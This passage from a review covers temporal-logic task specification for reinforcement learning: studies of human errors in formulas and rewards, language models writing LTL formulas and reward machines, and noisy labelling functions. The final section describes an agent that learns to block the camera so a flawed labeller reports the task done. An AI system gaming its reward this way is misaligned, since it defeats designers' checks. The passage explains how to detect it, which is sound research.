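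The correct LTL formula for "exactly once" is the one from the petrol-station example, "(not p) until (p and next always not p)". With the mistaken version, a car could visit the station five times, then never return, and still satisfy the formula with probability one.

### Checking a formula

A designer can also read a finished formula and look for unwanted behaviour that it allows. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a grid for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan meets it" or "invalid because some plan loses".

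Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

Participants' scores did not differ significantly between the formulas, English versions of them and decision trees, although participants preferred the English. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

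People do much better when they only have to judge one trace. In the follow-up on LTLf, students in the LTLf course and the symposium group wrongly matched a formula to a given trace in only 2% to 8% of answers. The participants and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that the hard part is thinking about all the traces a formula allows.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, asked 55 participants to judge ten specifications each as "valid" or "invalid". One group had to draw example traces before answering: three winning paths for "valid", or one losing path for "invalid". Another group did the same, but a program rejected paths that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing paths.

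The groups' scores of 66%, 67% and 62% did not differ significantly, although people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. Without the program's feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. Drawing correct paths did not always help. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Three winning paths cannot rule out a losing one, which would be enough to show that the specification is invalid. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for unusual traces and show them to the designer.

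### Mistakes in ordinary rewards

These error rates would matter less if people were even worse at writing ordinary rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food and water. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose one reward value for each combination of hunger and thirst, as well as a learning algorithm and its settings.

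A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise is correct. Yet 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties, and 53% ended up with a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task for some positions of the food and water. One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks sensible. The agent earns 0.3 whenever it is hungry but not thirsty, and going to the food risks the penalties for thirst. Most participants (83%) similarly ranked the states from worst to best, which often led them to overlook how rewards add up over time.

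The 53% is not directly comparable with the error rates for formulas. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as wrong if it led to a worse policy in any of 12 layouts, whereas the LTL studies counted a formula as wrong if it meant something different from the sentence. A wrong formula can still produce the right policy in a particular environment. None of these studies asked the same people to specify the same tasks in both ways, which would be necessary to find out which method is easier.

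Writing a formula avoids the participants' mistake with sums if the agent only maximises the probability of satisfying it. A designer who attaches numbers to formulas or writes a reward machine by hand can make both kinds of mistake.

### Formulas and machines from language models

A language model can write the formula instead. Researchers measure the result in several ways, and a high score on one says little about the others:

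- *Syntactic validity* only requires that a program can parse the formula. "Request → eventually coffee" passes, even if the designer needed "always" in front.
- *Equivalence* requires the formula to be true on exactly the same traces as a reference formula. "Not eventually not closed" passes if the reference is "always closed", although the text is different.
- *Task success* measures whether an agent trained with the specification completes the task. A machine with a mistake can pass if the mistake does not affect the policy that the agent learns.

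Language models can write valid formulas far more often than formulas with the right meaning. In tests in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid formulas 67% of the time but equivalent ones only 8% of the time. Five examples in the prompt raised these figures to 78% and 15%. The main problem was that the model's propositions did not match those in the task's description. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Mistral-7B, a small model. Adding an LTL grammar, relevant examples and other aids raised the share of valid formulas from 10% to 93%, but the share of equivalent ones only from 7% to 39%.

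The choice of test sentences also matters. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) generates formulas and uses rules to turn them into literal English, such as "always φ holds". Every sentence therefore has a known correct formula, but a person who starts with a vague wish may not phrase it so clearly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) instead tests six models on 15 requirements from real documents. Reviewers compared meanings with the help of formulas they had written by hand, so the result depends on how they read each requirement.

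Language models do far better on short commands for robots. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, gave Gemma-4-31B descriptions of each environment and of 12 tasks, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". The model listed the propositions, then wrote a reward machine for each task. Over ten runs per task, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to the experts' versions, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the experts' propositions, all 120 machines were correct. The newer model, the simpler sentences and the environment descriptions could all have contributed to the difference from GPT-4o's 8%.

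*ARM-FM* (Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) measured task success instead. GPT-4o wrote the reward machine, the code for the labelling function, and an English instruction for each machine state. Another model call criticised the result, and the process repeated. A person could also approve or correct the result. On three difficult grid tasks with keys and doors, an agent trained with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the baselines made no progress. An agent in a Minecraft-like world also learned to find a diamond, while an ordinary agent rarely came close.

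Both results are averages over three runs. They show that the machines were useful, but not that every detail was correct. The machines also rewarded intermediate steps, such as collecting a key, so denser feedback may again explain some of the improvement.

### Wrong labels

Even a correct machine needs accurate labels from its labelling function. The labelling code in *ARM-FM* reads the simulator's data, whereas Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B to label images. To test the labels separately from the machines, they trained all policies on machines written by experts.

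If a single wrong label can advance the machine, the machine may record a step as complete when it is not. To reduce this risk, Parac and Ardon keep a probability for each machine state and use knowledge about the environment. For example, a robot cannot open a locked drawer, so an "open drawer" label should not count until the robot has unlocked the drawer. The method needs some correctly labelled traces to estimate how often each label is wrong.

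The table gives success rates for three tasks with a simulated robot arm, averaged over five training runs:

| How the agent tracks the machine's state | Open drawer and window | Close and lock both | Put cube in drawer, open window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 59% | 16% | 53% |
| Probabilities without knowledge of the environment | 49% | 13% | 44% |
| Probabilities with knowledge of the environment | 98% | 53% | 73% |
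| Correct labels | 98% | 97% | 72% |

Probabilities alone did not help, but adding knowledge of the environment made up for the wrong labels in two of the three tasks. The exception was closing and locking, which depends on recognising a closed drawer and window, the states the image model recognised least reliably. The machine was correct in every row, so wrong labels account for the drop from 97% to 53%.

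Even rare labeling errors can matter. On a simple grid, the researchers randomly flipped 2% of the labels. The main text gives success rates for two tasks. Agents that trusted every label succeeded 55% of the time in one and 70% in the other, while agents using the full method succeeded 79% and 85% of the time.

Systematic labelling errors can be worse than random ones, because an agent can learn to trigger them. Suppose the labelling function outputs "drawer closed" whenever the robot's arm blocks the camera. Closing the drawer takes 20 steps and works 90% of the time, while blocking the camera takes 3 steps and always works. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for the label, the expected return is 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74, for closing the drawer and 0.99³, or about 0.97, for blocking the camera, so the agent learns to block the camera. The automaton accepts the resulting labels, so checking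 the formula or the automaton would not reveal the problem.

The success rates in *RM-VLM* do not show whether any agent learned a trick of this kind, because an agent that triggers false labels and an agent that just fails the task both count as failures. The robot-arm agents also had little opportunity to discover such tricks because they learned from a fixed set of recorded traces, whereas an agent that learns by acting can try new ways to trigger a label. A designer can check for such tricks by comparing the labels with the true state of the environment on traces from the *trained* agent, because a labelling function that was accurate on earlier recordings may be wrong in the situations the agent has learned to seek out.
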